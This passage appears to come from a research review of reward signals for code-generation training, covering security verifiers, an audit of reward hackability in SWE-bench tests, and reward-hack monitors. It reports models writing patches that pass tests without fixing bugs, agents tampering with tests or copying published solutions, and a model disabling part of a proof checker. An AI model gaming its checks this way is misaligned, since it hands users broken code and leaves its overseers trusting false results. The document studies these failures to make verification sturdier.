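The conditions favoured the analyzer, however. The attackers introduced known types of weakness at places chosen in advance, and the static check also used the list of dangerous calls that helped choose those places. CodeQL missed far more on the broad programming tasks that Dai and colleagues studied. The false-alarm rate may be overstated, though, because one failed exploit doesn't prove that a patch is secure.

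### Flaws that the attacks don't reach

An accurate verdict on a trace is useful only if the probe triggered the flaw. Let c be the share of vulnerable programs in which at least one probe triggers the flaw. If the crash test and rules recognise 97.4% of these cases, the whole check has a recall of 0.974·c. The table applies the limit from the second section, with a false-positive rate of 2.3%.

| Vulnerable programs triggered (c) | Recall | Largest functional advantage a strong penalty can offset |
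|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 37 |
| 95% | 93% | 13 |
| 80% | 78% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 49% | 1.9 |

With half the vulnerable programs untriggered, this highly accurate verifier would be a weaker reward than the detector in the worked example.

FALCON's attackers miss some flaws. When Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write one probe per task, the probes exposed an apparent flaw in 20% of the programs that GPT-5.4 had written for CWEval. Using 10 to 20 probes per task raised this to 40%, although accumulating false alarms may explain part of the increase. A smaller attacker, GPT-OSS-20B, reached only 17% with as many probes. The 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the probes for reinforcement learning may have missed even more.

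The rules also cover only 33 CWE entries, a small part of the catalogue, and reinforcement learning did not use the judge that might recognise other weaknesses. Larger programs make coverage harder still. On SusVibes, a benchmark in which agents edit whole Python repositories, feedback from FALCON raised the average share of tasks that met the security standard by only 3 to 5 percentage points, to between 17% and 25%.

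Running code also takes longer than reading it. In *Peer Pressure*, training speed was limited by the time the system needed to build and test each patched application. The exploit itself added little time because it was a single request to an application that was already running. Some code can't run because it needs a database or an outside service that the sandbox lacks.

FALCON's reinforcement learning results suggest that its blind spot mattered less than those of REAL's analyzer and SecCodePRM, but a generator could still earn the full reward for flawed code if none of the fixed attacks triggered the flaw.

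### Unit tests that accept wrong patches

Unit tests also run the code, and a generator can satisfy them without doing the task. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often this is possible on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. An attacking model saw the bug report, the tests and part of the correct fix, and tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran each passing patch alongside the correct fix and counted it as a successful attack only if the two behaved differently on some input.

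Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%, averaged over three runs, and for 32.0% when it couldn't see the correct fix. The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

A patch that differs from the reference fix isn't always wrong, since a bug report may allow several solutions. Counting only differences on inputs that the report describes lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with the fix in view. In many of the clear cases, the patch handled the specific inputs in the tests but didn't solve the general problem.

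These models were instructed to cheat, unlike an ordinary generator. To see what tests reward in practice, Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and become training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Two language-model reviewers agreed that 6.4% were wrong fixes, and at least one judged 10.5% to be wrong. No person checked these labels. One of the wrong fixes passed its tests even though it removed encryption and signature checks from a service that issues login tokens.

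### Repairing the tests

Rajan also had a language model write extra tests to reject the wrong patches. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the correct fix, 65 rejected it. A generator trained with those tests would lose reward for solving the task correctly.

In a run that didn't filter out such tests, a language-model judge labeled seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired. Rajan ran the tests and could confirm only one repair. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, relied on the judge and reported nine repairs among eleven tasks. It also put the share of exploitable tasks at 28.6%, which was too high because it counted three tasks whose only passing patches were the correct fix. Checking every claim by running the code corrected both figures.

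Later attempts to repair the tests were more successful. Rajan kept a new test only if the correct fix passed it and the wrong fix failed it. This produced a usable test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B. Each test blocks a known wrong fix, but other wrong fixes may still pass.

A benchmark can still be gamed after extensive repairs. SWE-bench Pro V2's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of the original 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found patches for 23 of them that passed the tests without solving the task.

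### Keeping pace with the generator

*The Verification Horizon* treats such failures as a general problem, because any verifier only approximates what the user wants. Unit tests take little compute and are fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges can assess more of it, but a stronger generator learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers are too slow to score every program in training.

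Fixing one weakness can leave another. After the Qwen Team removed some leaked information from its coding agents' training tasks, agents that tampered with the tests solved 47% of tasks, compared with an average of 60%. But agents that looked up a published solution passed 72% of the time. The team therefore added a monitor that penalised such shortcuts. Periodically during training, a reviewing model examined recent attempts, and the team added any new kind of cheating to the monitor's list.

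This monitor produced the drop in cheating described in the previous section. The figures come from the monitor, so any cheating it missed is counted as honest work. The total pass rate, including passes obtained by cheating, fell from about 69% to 61%, as one would expect if the agents gave up some successful shortcuts. Models can miss a lot of cheating. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), the best model had an F1 score of 45% when it judged coding sessions one at a time and 63% when it compared several.

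The experiment compared an updated monitor with no monitor, not with a fixed one, so it can't show how much the updates contributed. It gives only limited support to the claim in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward stays effective as a generator improves.

The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which proves that no algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every possible program. That rules out a perfect general detector of vulnerabilities. But the theorem applies equally to each updated version of a verifier, and it doesn't establish whether training will find the errors. The case for updating depends more on results such as Rajan's, where a stronger attacker found over twice as many exploitable tasks when the tests stayed the same.

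### What a proof can exclude

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that, under certain assumptions, a program has a stated property on every input, including inputs that nobody tried. For the customer lookup, the property might be that the name never becomes part of the query's code. A valid proof would rule out SQL injection through the name.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a proof system can leave some secure programs unproved. A developer would have to decide how to reward unproved programs in training. Treating them as secure would recreate FALCON's blind spot when it lacks evidence. Penalising them would ensure that every program violating the property is penalised, so a large enough penalty could outweigh any functional advantage. But it would also penalise secure code that is hard to prove secure, and a generator that rarely produces a provable program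 would have little to learn from.

A proof also shows only that the program meets its specification, the statement of what the program must do. Proving that a name can't alter the query doesn't show that the person asking has permission to see the customer's record. If the specification leaves out permissions, the proof can miss flaws in permission checks, just as an analyzer without a rule for them would. A generator that writes its own specification could choose one that is easy to satisfy.

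The proof also relies on assumptions about libraries, the compiler and the proof checker. In one of the benchmarks Rajan attacked, a model got a proof accepted by disabling part of the checker. A developer who rewards proofs therefore has to run the checker where the generator's code cannot change it.
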